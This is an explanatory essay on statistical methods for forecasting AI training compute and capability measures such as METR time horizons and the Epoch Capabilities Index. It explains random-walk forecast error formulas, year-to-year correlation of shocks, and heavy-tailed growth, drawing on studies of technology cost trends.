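# Forecasting AI Compute and Capabilities When Growth Is Volatile and Heavy-Tailed

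## Growth rates, shocks and forecast ranges

AI forecasters often measure a quantity over several years, estimate how fast it has grown, and extrapolate that growth into the future. The best-known such quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Forecasters also track measures of capability, such as models' scores on standard tests or the length of the tasks they complete. Several of these quantities have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters plot them on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line. They then extend the line and draw a range around the extension to show how wrong it may be.

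A forecast's range often matters more than its central estimate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the falling costs of 53 technologies and warned that a single-number forecast can be dangerous when the uncertainty is large and people take the number too seriously. Forecasters usually derive the range from assumptions about how growth varies from one period to the next, such as that a fast year has no bearing on the year after, or that no year departs very far from the average.

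### Growth on a logarithmic scale

Suppose a quantity grows 3-fold in one year, 5-fold in the next and 8-fold in the third, so it ends up 120 times larger. The plain average of the three factors, 5.33, overstates the growth, because three years at that rate would give a 152-fold rise. Averaging the logarithms of the factors gives the right total, because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the factors. The natural logarithms are 1.10, 1.61 and 2.08, which add up to 4.79, the logarithm of 120. Their average of 1.60 corresponds to a factor of 4.93, which gives 120 after three years.

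Each of those three logarithms is a log-increment, the change in the natural logarithm of a quantity over one period. If a quantity grows by a factor of g each year, its yearly log-increment is ln g. A doubling is a log-increment of 0.693, so the doubling time in months is 12 × 0.693 / ln g.

| Growth per year | Log-increment per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.69 | 12 months |
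| 3 times | 1.10 | 7.6 months |
| 4 times | 1.39 | 6 months |
| 5 times | 1.61 | 5.2 months |
| 7 times | 1.95 | 4.3 months |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 3.6 months |

On the logarithmic scale, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor also produce errors of equal size. An estimate three times too high is off by +1.10, and one three times too low is off by −1.10.

### Four series

Figures for training compute come mostly from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. Its *Data on AI Models*, a database of more than 3,000 models as of September 2025, puts growth since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, a doubling every 5.6 months. Training compute for the largest language models has grown faster, at about 5 times a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI figure from February 2026 that Heffernan cites in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Epoch AI's staff estimate many of the database's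 entries from a model's design or from its training hardware and duration, and they label records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30.

A benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule, and a record is a result better than every earlier one on the same task. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) examined records on 385 AI tasks, using published results for 10,439 algorithms from Papers with Code. Scores on different tasks are in different units, so Yin and Wang studied when records were set, measuring time by the number of attempts.

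METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives figures for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with those tasks. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

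The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, built from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI compares the benchmarks' difficulty using models tested on several of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that one number can represent a model's capability and acknowledges that this is an oversimplification. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 points and GPT-5 scores 150.

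The ECI has an arbitrary zero, so it is meaningless to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to take the logarithm of a score. Forecasters therefore treat it differently from the other series and extend the score itself in a straight line, in points per year. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the index already behaves somewhat like a logarithm.

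It is less settled whether a logarithmic scale suits time horizons, since it treats every tenfold rise as the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Drift, volatility and independence

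The drift of a series is its average log-increment, or underlying growth rate. A shock is a year's log-increment minus the drift, and volatility is the standard deviation of the log-increments. In the example of threefold, fivefold and eightfold growth, the drift is 1.60, the shocks are −0.50, +0.01 and +0.48, and the volatility is 0.49. Growth is about threefold in a year one standard deviation below the drift and about eightfold in a year one standard deviation above it.

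Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and volatility of costs for many technologies. Drift is negative when costs fall. Over 38 years, the cost of transistors had a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24, so it fell by 39% in an average year and by 23% to 52% in years within one standard deviation of the average. DNA sequencing, with 13 years of data, had a drift of −0.84 and a volatility of 0.83. Its cost barely fell in a year one standard deviation worse than average, and fell by 81% in a year one standard deviation better.

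In their data, technologies that improve faster are generally also more volatile, and a straight-line fit puts volatility at about three-quarters of the drift, plus 0.02. On that relation, a quantity growing fivefold a year would have a volatility of about 1.2. This extrapolation is a stretch, because their fastest improver, DNA sequencing, moved only about half as fast, and their data cover costs rather than quantities of compute. Still, it is a reason not to assume that fast growth is smooth.

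Shocks are independent when the size and direction of one give no information about the next. The variance of a shock is the square of its standard deviation, and the variances of independent shocks add. Four independent years with a volatility of 0.5 therefore have a total variance of 4 × 0.25 = 1 and a standard deviation of 1.0, or a factor of 2.7 either way. If every year repeated the first year's shock, the standard deviation would be 2.0, a factor of 7.4.

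Real series seem to lie between these cases. Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that cost changes are positively correlated from year to year, though they noted that averaging prices over a year can produce some of that correlation by itself. Yin and Wang found that the longer a task has gone without a new record, the longer the next record tends to take.

Forecasting models differ in whether they treat shocks as permanent. In a random walk with drift, each period adds the drift plus a random shock, and the shock's effect is permanent. If a quantity that normally grows fivefold only triples one year, every later value is 40% lower than it would have been. Trend-line regression fits a straight line to the logarithms against time and treats deviations as temporary, so after a bad year the forecast returns immediately to the line. The two models can fit the same history about equally well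 but give very different forecast ranges.

### Heavy tails

A standard deviation describes shocks well when they follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, where extremes are very rare. The chance that a normal shock is more than three standard deviations above the average is about 1 in 740, and the chance that it is more than six above is about 1 in a billion.

Under a heavy-tailed distribution extreme values are far more likely, because the probability of exceeding a value x falls off only like a power of x:

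P(shock > x) ∝ x^(−α)

The power α is the tail index. Doubling the threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by 8 when the tail index is 3, by 4 when it is 2, and by 2 when it is 1. Suppose the tail index is 2 and one year in 40 has a shock above 1, meaning growth more than 2.7 times the usual factor. Then one year in 160 has a shock above 2, or more than 7.4 times the usual factor. At a tail index of 2 or below, the variance is infinite, so the volatility computed from data does not converge as more data come in. At 1 or below, the mean does not exist either, so there is no drift to estimate.

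Yin and Wang report that waiting times between records follow a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, both in AI and in eight other fields, including superconductors and Formula 1 racing. That exponent describes the probability of a wait of exactly w attempts. The tail index describes the probability of a wait longer than w attempts and is one lower, so it lies between 1 and 2. If the power law holds, the average wait is finite but the variance is infinite, though Yin and Wang caution that power laws are hard to establish from data.

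Farmer and Lafond looked for heavy tails in their forecast errors and found little sign of them. Their result concerns the size of changes in cost, so it is compatible with the result on the time between records. Neither result shows how large the jumps in training compute or AI capability can be.

### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

A confidence interval is a range for an estimated parameter, such as the growth rate. A prediction interval is a range for a future value, so it must also cover future shocks. The difference between the two is large, and published forecasts do not always make clear which one they show.

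Suppose 16 yearly log-increments average 1.61 with a volatility of 0.5, and the shocks are independent and normal. The standard error of the average is 0.5 / √16 = 0.125. A 90% confidence interval extends 1.75 standard errors either side of the average, from 1.39 to 1.83, or growth of 4.0 to 6.2 times a year. A forecast of next year's growth must also include that year's shock, which adds a variance of 0.25 to the 0.016 from the uncertain average. The combined standard deviation is 0.515, so the 90% prediction interval runs from 0.71 to 2.51, or growth of 2 to 12 times. A longer history would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width but barely narrow the prediction interval, which would still run from 2.2 to 11.4 times with unlimited data.

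Estimating a growth rate from a shorter period can make its confidence interval much wider. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Using only data since February 2022, the estimate was 4.4, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Compounded over three years, the first interval implies growth by a factor of 51 to 97, and the second by a factor of 3 to 1,600. Both ranges reflect only uncertainty about the growth rate and do not allow for future shocks.

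Many such intervals come from a bootstrap, which redraws the data many times with replacement, refits the trend each time and uses the spread of the estimates as the uncertainty. The interval depends on what the analyst redraws. METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, or growth of 4.8 to 10.6 times a year. Its bootstrap redraws tasks, groups of related tasks and runs, so the interval reflects how much the estimate might change with a different set of tasks. It does not account for how far next year's models may stray from the trend.

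### Short histories

A structural break is a lasting change in the growth rate or level of a series, and no interval fitted to earlier data allows for it. Scores on the version of the ECI used by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, may show a recent break. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind METR's wider conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

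At first, a single large shock looks the same as the start of a lasting change in the growth rate. Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but they used simulated data with a single clean change in the rate.

Researchers usually test a forecasting method with hindcasts, which are forecasts made from a past date using only the data available then and compared with what followed. Farmer and Lafond's series often had only 15 or 20 points, too few to test a model of the shocks one technology at a time, so they pooled all 53 series and tested the model on more than 6,000 hindcasts. AI forecasters have no such pool, because Epoch AI's database has thousands of models but only about 16 years of growth since 2010, and METR's January 2026 revision re-estimated 14 models. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*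 (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts and of independent validation among the field's main weaknesses.

The reliability of a forecast range depends on its assumptions about shocks, which are hard to check with short series. A shock that comes on average once in 20 years will be missing from a ten-year history about 60% of the time, so a smooth decade is weak evidence that growth has no large jumps. For each of the four series, we need to distinguish the part of a published range that the data support from the part that depends on assuming future shocks will be independent and mild.

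## How forecast error grows under a random walk

A random walk with drift gives much wider long-range forecast intervals than trend-line regression because it treats shocks as permanent. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for how forecast errors grow under a random walk and tested it in hindcasts.

### Temporary and permanent shocks

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of a quantity in year t and μ its drift. Trend-line regression assumes

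y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

where e(t) is the deviation from the line in year t and has no connection with the deviation in any other year. The random walk with drift assumes

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

where n(t) is the shock in year t. Each year starts from wherever the previous year ended. Substituting the same formula for y(t−1), then for y(t−2), and so on back to the start gives

y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

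The two models now differ only in their last term, which is the deviation for year t in the trend line and the sum of all shocks since the beginning in the random walk.

Under a random walk, the error of a forecast τ years ahead is the sum of τ annual shocks. If the shocks are independent and have volatility K, the variance of the error is τK². By contrast, if the growth rate were known exactly, a trend-line forecast would be as uncertain one year ahead as ten, because its error would be a single deviation from the trend.

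In practice forecasters have to estimate the growth rate, and a small mistake in the slope turns into a larger miss with every year. Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, showed that the variance then grows with the square of the horizon under both models. The sizes are still very different. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the forecast variance of a trend line fitted to T observations as approximately

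s²(1 + 4/T + 12τ/T² + 12τ²/T³)

where s² is the variance of the deviations. With 20 observations and a horizon of 10 years, the bracket comes to 1.65, so having to estimate the line adds only 65% to the variance. For a random walk with the same history and horizon, the variance is 15 times that of a single shock.

Each of these formulas is right only if the forecaster has picked the right model. Clements and Hendry simulated 100-period histories of a random walk and of a trend line, with growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%, and fitted both models to each. When they fitted a trend line to a random walk, the regression's standard error for the growth rate was 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates actually varied by 0.51, twelve times as much. This understatement, which makes a forecaster overconfident, grows roughly with the square root of the number of observations. When they fitted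 a random walk to data that followed a trend line, the reported error was about ten times too large, which makes a forecaster too cautious.

A trend line also does badly at short horizons if the data follow a random walk, because the forecast starts from the line instead of from the latest value. By Clements and Hendry's formula, with 200 observations its squared errors one period ahead are 28 times those of the random-walk model. With ten observations, they are about 2.4 times as large at one year and 1.4 times at five.

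The data are seldom enough to determine which model applies. Farmer and Lafond judged most of their series far too short for the standard tests of whether shocks are permanent, so they relied on forecasting performance instead. Even a long series can be ambiguous. Using UK national income from 1870 to 1993, Clements and Hendry found that the trend line's forecast ranges were generally too narrow and the random walk's too wide. The simple trend line was the least accurate of their models up to 50 years ahead. Trend-line models did better beyond that, but few forecasts reached that far.

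Shocks may also fade over several years, which neither model allows. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, studied what countries pay for a solar installation apart from the panels, such as other equipment, installation and permits. When a country's cost departs from the global average, it drifts back over about five to seven years. Such a shock is nearly permanent in a one-year forecast but barely matters in a 20-year one.

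Clements and Hendry also simulated shocks that fade slowly, with 90% of each deviation from the trend line carrying over into the next period. Although the trend-line model was the true one, the random walk produced better forecasts when the history had fewer than 50 observations, because it has only one parameter to estimate. When the series was a random walk but most of each shock disappeared in the next period, the trend line produced better forecasts with fewer than 100 observations. Yearly AI series have far fewer than 50 observations, so the choice of model depends less on which one is true in the very long run than on how much of a shock survives over the forecast horizon.

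### From yearly shocks to a forecast range

Farmer and Lafond begin with the simplest possible forecast. The forecaster averages the last m log-increments to get an estimated drift, μ̂, and extends it from the latest value:

forecast for year t+τ = y(t) + μ̂τ

Log-increments add up, so their average is the latest log value minus the log value m years earlier, divided by m. The values in between affect the estimate of volatility but not the central forecast.

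Under the random walk, the true value in year t+τ is y(t) + μτ plus the τ shocks that arrive in the meantime. Subtracting the forecast leaves

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n(t+1) + … + n(t+τ)

The term τ(μ − μ̂) is the mistake in the drift multiplied by the number of years for which the forecaster extends it. An average of m independent shocks has variance K²/m, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which gives τ²K²/m. The future shocks have a total variance of τK². Past shocks determine the mistake in the drift, and they are independent of future shocks, so the two variances add:

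variance of error = K²A, where A = τ + τ²/m

In A, the τ term comes from accumulated shocks and the τ²/m term comes from uncertainty about the drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the history (τ = m). At longer horizons, most of the uncertainty comes from the drift.

The forecaster does not know K either, and must use K̂, the standard deviation of the same m log-increments. This adds another source of error, since a short history may happen to be unusually calm. If the shocks are normal, the error divided by K√A follows a standard normal distribution, and (m−1)K̂²/K² follows a chi-squared distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of m−1 squared standard normal variables. Combining the two gives

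error / (K̂√A) ~ Student distribution with m−1 degrees of freedom

The Student distribution is shaped like the normal distribution but has more probability in its tails, especially when m is small. The average of (error/K̂)² is A × (m−1)/(m−3). For a window of five log-increments (m = 5), this is twice what it would be if K were known. The average is infinite at m = 3, so the formula applies only with at least four log-increments.

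The right-hand side does not depend on the technology's drift or volatility, or on the horizon. After rescaling, errors for milk and for transistors, at one year and at 20 years, should therefore all follow the same distribution, which is why Farmer and Lafond could pool their series.

For a quantity with an estimated volatility of 0.5, a history of ten log-increments and a horizon of five years, A = 5 + 25/10 = 7.5, and the standard deviation of the error is 0.5 × √7.5 = 1.37. With nine degrees of freedom, 90% of the Student distribution lies within 1.83 of zero, so the 90% range extends 2.51 either side of the central forecast on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 12 either way. If the quantity has been growing fivefold a year, the central forecast is 3,125-fold growth over the five years, and the range runs from about 250-fold to about 38,000-fold.

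The normal distribution would have given a factor of 9.5, so not knowing the volatility widens the range, but the choice of model matters much more. A forecaster who fitted a trend line to the same kind of history, 11 yearly values from a random walk with a volatility of 0.5, would typically report a range of only about a factor of 3.3 either way.

Farmer and Lafond assume that the shocks are independent draws from one normal distribution, but some steps of the derivation need less than that. The variance must be finite, because otherwise K, K²/m and τK² are undefined. Independence lets the variances add, both within the average of past shocks and across future ones, and keeps the error in the estimated drift independent of the future shocks. Zero correlation would be enough for the variance formula. Normality is needed only to turn the variance into a range, through the chi-squared distribution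 of K̂² and the Student distribution that follows from it. It matters less for the future shocks at long horizons, since the sum of many independent shocks with finite variance is close to normal. The formula also assumes constant drift and volatility, so it does not cover a structural break after the forecast date.

### Shocks that carry over into the next year

Statisticians call the correlation of a series with its own past autocorrelation. Farmer and Lafond allow for the positive autocorrelation in their cost data by letting part of each shock arrive a year late:

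y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

The v(t) are independent normal shocks with variance σ², and θ is the fraction of a shock that recurs in the following year. A mid-year price cut has this effect because it lowers the average price for that year and then lowers the next year's average further. Log-increments in neighbouring years have a correlation of θ/(1+θ²), and those two or more years apart are uncorrelated. When θ is 0.63, the correlation between neighbouring years is 0.45.

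The volatility of the log-increments is now given by K² = (1+θ²)σ². If the forecaster goes on making the same simple forecast, the variance of the error becomes σ²A*, where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

When θ = 0, A* equals A. For a forecaster using measured volatility, A*/(1+θ²) replaces A in the earlier formula. The rescaled error then follows the Student distribution only approximately. In Farmer and Lafond's simulations, the approximation is excellent for more than 30 log-increments but less accurate for small windows.

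The correction matters because a shock of size 1 eventually raises the level by 1 + θ. For long histories and horizons, it multiplies the forecast error variance by about (1+θ)²/(1+θ²), which is 1.9 at θ = 0.63. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) recommends this factor as a simple approximation.

In the example with a volatility of 0.5, ten log-increments, a five-year horizon and θ = 0.63, A* is 17.7 and A*/(1+θ²) is 12.7. The 90% range widens from a factor of 12 to a factor of 26 in either direction, so it runs from about 120 to about 82,000 around the central forecast of 3,125. The approximation from Lafond and colleagues would give a factor of 32, so the full formula is worth using for a history this short.

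The table shows the 90% range for the same volatility and history at four horizons. Each entry is the factor by which the outcome may exceed or fall short of the central forecast.

| Years ahead | Independent shocks (θ = 0) | θ = 0.25 | θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 12 | 19 | 26 |
| 10 | 60 | 130 | 230 |

Correlation between years makes no difference one year ahead, because the measured volatility already reflects how much a single year can vary. It matters once errors from several years add up. A forecaster who checks a model only on next year's value could therefore find nothing wrong with assuming independence and still publish a five-year range that is much too narrow.

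The ten-year factors describe uncertainty in the level, and the average growth rate is less uncertain. For a quantity that has grown fivefold a year, a factor of 60 in either direction over ten years corresponds to average growth of between 3.3 and 7.5 times a year. The range for a single year is wider, from 1.9 to 13 times.

### Volatility clustering and long memory

Shocks can be uncorrelated and still depend on one another. In share prices, the best-studied case, a large move yesterday makes a large move today more likely but does not help predict whether it will be up or down. This pattern is called volatility clustering. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot observed in 1963 that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes – of either sign" (quoted in the review *Econophysics*, 2009).

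Researchers detect volatility clustering by correlating the sizes of changes, ignoring their signs. *Clustering of volatility as a multiscale phenomenon* reports that changes in a New York stock index and in the dollar–mark exchange rate are practically uncorrelated with earlier changes, but their sizes remain correlated up to about 150 days apart. *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets* (2023) finds the same pattern in newer data on minute-to-minute price changes. For most of the stocks, the correlation between the sizes of changes stays above the noise level for more than 100 minutes.

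With uncorrelated shocks and finite variance, K²A is the average squared error over many forecasts, but it can be far off for a particular forecast. Suppose volatility is 0.25 in calm periods and 0.75 in turbulent ones, and a forecaster has ten calm years of data. The formula gives a five-year range of a factor of 3.5 either way. If the next five years are turbulent, the range should be a factor of about 17. When volatility clusters, calm tends to persist for a while and then end, so a calm history is a better guide to next year than to later years.

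Long memory is a more extreme form of dependence, in which correlations die away so slowly that their sum is infinite. Financial volatility behaves roughly this way, but Farmer and Lafond considered long memory in growth itself, where fast years tend to be followed by other fast years, even decades later. The variance of the accumulated shocks would then grow like τ^(2H) instead of τ, where the Hurst exponent H lies between ½ and 1. At H = 0.75, the variance would be about 11K² instead of 5K² after five years, and about 89K² instead of 20K² after 20 years. They thought long memory quite likely beforehand, because it arises naturally when the underlying process changes over time, as technology does. If the drift wanders, the squared error can grow even faster than τ².

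### The hindcast of 53 technologies

The test data came mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Farmer and Lafond had yearly figures for 66 technologies in chemicals, computer hardware, energy, consumer goods, food and genomics. They wanted technologies that were improving, so they dropped 13, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose average decline in cost was not statistically significant at the 10% level. They applied this filter to each technology's complete history, which a forecaster at a past date could not have seen. The remaining 53 therefore probably include too few technologies whose early progress later stalled, which makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is.

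For each technology, they moved through the data year by year, estimating drift and volatility from the last five log-increments, forecasting every later year for which they had data, and recording the errors. They used only five increments to leave as many years as possible for testing. This produced 8,212 forecasts, including 6,391 for horizons of up to 20 years, the limit they set for the main analysis.

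Those 6,391 forecasts are not independent. For the same technology, a forecast from 1980 for 1990 and one from 1981 for 1991 share most of their future shocks and most of their history. A few long series also dominate the sample, since the number of possible forecasts grows with the square of a series' length. US milk, with 79 years of data, supplies about 1,270 of the forecasts. Farmer and Lafond found that their results did not change qualitatively when they gave every technology equal weight or discarded half the technologies at random.

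To account for the overlap, they simulated artificial copies of the whole dataset, in which each technology had its own drift, volatility and number of years but the shocks followed the model exactly. They then ran the same hindcast on each copy. The spread of results across copies showed how far the real errors could depart from the formula by chance.

With independent shocks (θ = 0), the model predicted squared errors about half as large as the real ones, a gap well outside what chance would produce. Setting θ = 0.63 matched the errors across the 20 horizons. The fit was weakest one and two years ahead, where the real errors were still larger than predicted, at the edge of the error bars. The rescaled errors also fit the Student distribution when θ was 0.63. Depending on how Farmer and Lafond measured the discrepancy, 16% to 21% of the artificial datasets departed from that distribution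 by more than the real data did, compared with 0.1% to 1.1% for θ = 0.25.

The value 0.63 was chosen because it matched these same errors, so the match is not an independent test. Still, this one value fit the errors at 20 horizons, which was not guaranteed.

It is hard to explain why θ is as high as 0.63. Separate estimates for each technology averaged only 0.27, after excluding eight implausible values at or near ±1. The individual estimates are very uncertain, but the gap suggests that θ = 0.63 reflects more than how shocks carry over from year to year. It probably also absorbs other departures from the model, such as drifts that change over time. Structural breaks in the data increase the actual errors, and the model can account for them only through a higher θ. Heavy tails are a less likely explanation, since heavy-tailed shocks in simulations raised the errors mainly at short horizons.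 AI forecasters who measure the autocorrelation of a series and put it into the A* formula may therefore still get too narrow a range.

Farmer and Lafond found no strong support for long memory either. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the random walk predicts, and they did not pursue the idea further. Their test was not especially sensitive, though, because with a window of five log-increments, four-fifths of A at 20 years comes from the uncertain drift. That contribution grows with the square of the horizon regardless of how future shocks behave.

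Forecast errors shrank as the window of past data lengthened from 4 to 16 log-increments, by about as much as the formula predicts for a constant drift. This is evidence against the common practice of estimating growth from only the latest few years, at least for these technologies. Accounting for the correlation between years improved the forecasts themselves far less, reducing squared errors by only a few percent, and by less at longer horizons. There was also some sign that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years, though few technologies have data that long.

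Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to be more volatile, and drift accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility on a straight-line fit. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this, but suggested that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. Either way, a forecaster who estimates the volatility of a fast-growing quantity from slower-growing ones will make the range too narrow.

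Solar panel prices since 2013 provide a test of Farmer and Lafond's forecast. From 33 log-increments, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. With θ = 0.63, they gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt. Their formula gives a central forecast for 2023 of about $0.30, with a 90% range from $0.09 to $0.99. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the actual cost in 2023 at $0.26, in 2020 dollars. The central forecast was good, but the range was more than tenfold, so it would have included the actual cost even if the central forecast had been much worse.

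### Whether production data improve the forecast

Time alone does not make a technology cheaper, and a forecaster might hope to do better by using a cause. An experience curve, or Wright's law, relates cost to cumulative production. Each doubling of all the units ever made lowers the cost by a constant percentage. Lafond and colleagues compared it with the random walk with drift on 51 of the technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They expressed Wright's law in the same form as the random walk:

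y(t) − y(t−1) = ω(x(t) − x(t−1)) + η(t)

Here x(t) is the logarithm of cumulative production, ω is the strength of the effect and η(t) is a shock that never reverses. The same kind of hindcast gave the experience curve an advantage by using the production that actually followed.

It did only slightly better, and the two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. This is because production tends to grow exponentially, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly, since a single good or bad year changes a running total very little. If production has drift g and volatility q, and q is small, the volatility of cumulative production is approximately q × √tanh(g/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. For production that grows about 10% a year with a volatility of 0.1, this is 0.022. Cumulative production is then almost a straight line on the logarithmic scale and adds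 little information beyond the date. At a drift of 1.61, or fivefold growth a year, the same formula gives cumulative production four-fifths of the volatility of production, so it might be easier to tell the two methods apart on quantities that grow as fast as training compute.

The measured autocorrelation was again lower than the forecast errors implied. After Lafond and colleagues removed nine extreme values, it averaged 0.19 across technologies, while the value that matched the forecast errors was about 0.4. This second value changed with the window and the maximum horizon, which they took as a sign that the model was somewhat wrong. They also warned of strong sample bias, because the database consists of examples that earlier researchers had published as experience curves.

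The two laws give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036, so deployment has to slow down before then. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if solar costs kept falling at their historical rate, but $12 to $15 under Wright's law with slower deployment. They call the two laws the best statistical methods so far for forecasting average global costs and say the choice between them is an open question.

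### Costs and quantities

All but a few of the 53 series measure the cost of making something. The exceptions, such as milk and cars, measure performance. None of the series measures AI capability or training compute, and most of the technologies improved by less than 10% a year.

Training compute also differs from a unit cost because it is a quantity that companies decide to buy, which makes it more like production. Farmer and Lafond looked briefly at production and expected it to depart from exponential growth more systematically than costs do. They noted that a forecast of nuclear power made in 1980 from production alone would have been far more optimistic than one made when they were writing. In later work, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*) replaced the straight line with an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and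 then levels off. Their 90% prediction interval for solar electricity in 2050 runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year, with a median of about 85.

For now, the formulas for A and A* are the best-tested starting point for an AI forecast range. However, the value θ = 0.63 comes from data on chemicals, electronics and milk, and it may be too low or too high for AI. INET Oxford, the economics institute where Farmer and Lafond work, now has a programme on technological change that will also track the performance and spread of AI.

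## What heavy-tailed growth does to a forecast

Forecasters usually turn the variance K²A into a forecast range using the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many shocks approaches a normal distribution even if the individual shocks are far from normal. *Generalised central limit theorems for growth rate distribution of complex systems* (2013) gives the theorem's three conditions: the shocks have the same distribution, are independent, and have finite variance.

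Heavy-tailed shocks with a tail index above 2 meet the third condition, so the theorem applies, although its approximation may take many more years to become accurate than a forecast covers. With a tail index below 2, the variance is infinite, so the sum approaches a different distribution and the formula for A does not apply.

### Heavy tails with finite variance

The Student distribution with 3 degrees of freedom has a tail index of 3 and a finite variance. Here it describes the shocks, whereas in the random-walk formula it describes the forecast errors. The table compares it with a normal distribution with the same volatility of 0.5.

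| Shock above the drift | Growth compared with a usual year | Chance under normal shocks | Chance under Student shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1 in 6 | 1 in 11 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 times | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 1 in 740 | 1 in 140 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 times | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 320 |
| 3.0 | 20 times | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,050 |

The chance that growth in a given year is at least 2 log units above the drift is about 3 in 100,000 if shocks are normal and about 3 in 1,000 if they follow a Student's t distribution. In such a year, a quantity that usually grows fivefold would grow at least 37-fold.

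Moderate shocks are rarer under the Student distribution than under the normal, because a few very large shocks account for much of its variance. *Pricing European Options with a Log Student's t-Distribution* (Cassidy, Hamp and Ouyed, 2009) gives quantiles that put 90% of Student shocks within 1.36 standard deviations of the average, compared with 1.64 for normal shocks. At a volatility of 0.5, the 90% range for one year is therefore a factor of 2.0 in either direction, slightly narrower than the normal range of 2.3. But the shock that only one year in 1,000 exceeds is a factor of 19 under the Student distribution and 4.7 under the normal. A forecaster who publishes a 90% range and checks it against a few years of data will therefore probably not notice this kind of heavy tail.

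Adding up several years brings the total closer to a normal distribution, but slowly. A normal total has a 0.03 in 1,000 chance of being more than four standard deviations above its average. For Student shocks, the chance is 3.1 in 1,000 after one year, 1.9 after five and still 1.1 after 20. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) describes a central zone in which the sum of n such shocks looks normal, with power-law tails outside it. The edge of the zone moves outward as √(n log n) and the standard deviation of the sum grows as √n, so the edge measured in standard deviations moves outward only as √(log n).

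Extreme totals also tend to come from a single extreme year, so a forecast of very fast growth over five years is mostly a forecast of one year of extraordinary growth. For five years at a volatility of 0.5, four standard deviations of the total are 4.5 log units. The chance that one of the five shocks exceeds 4.5 is about 1.5 in 1,000, which is three-quarters of the 1.9 in 1,000 chance that the total does. Physicists call this the single big jump principle. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) states that, for independent heavy-tailed shocks, the sum has the same distribution as its largest term far out in the tail.

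### Infinite variance and stable distributions

A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same shape as a single draw, apart from its position and width. The normal distribution is stable, and Paul Lévy described the rest of the family in the 1920s. Each member has an index α between 0 and 2, with α = 2 for the normal distribution. Stable distributions with α below 2 have power-law tails with tail index α (Weron, *Levy-stable distributions revisited*).

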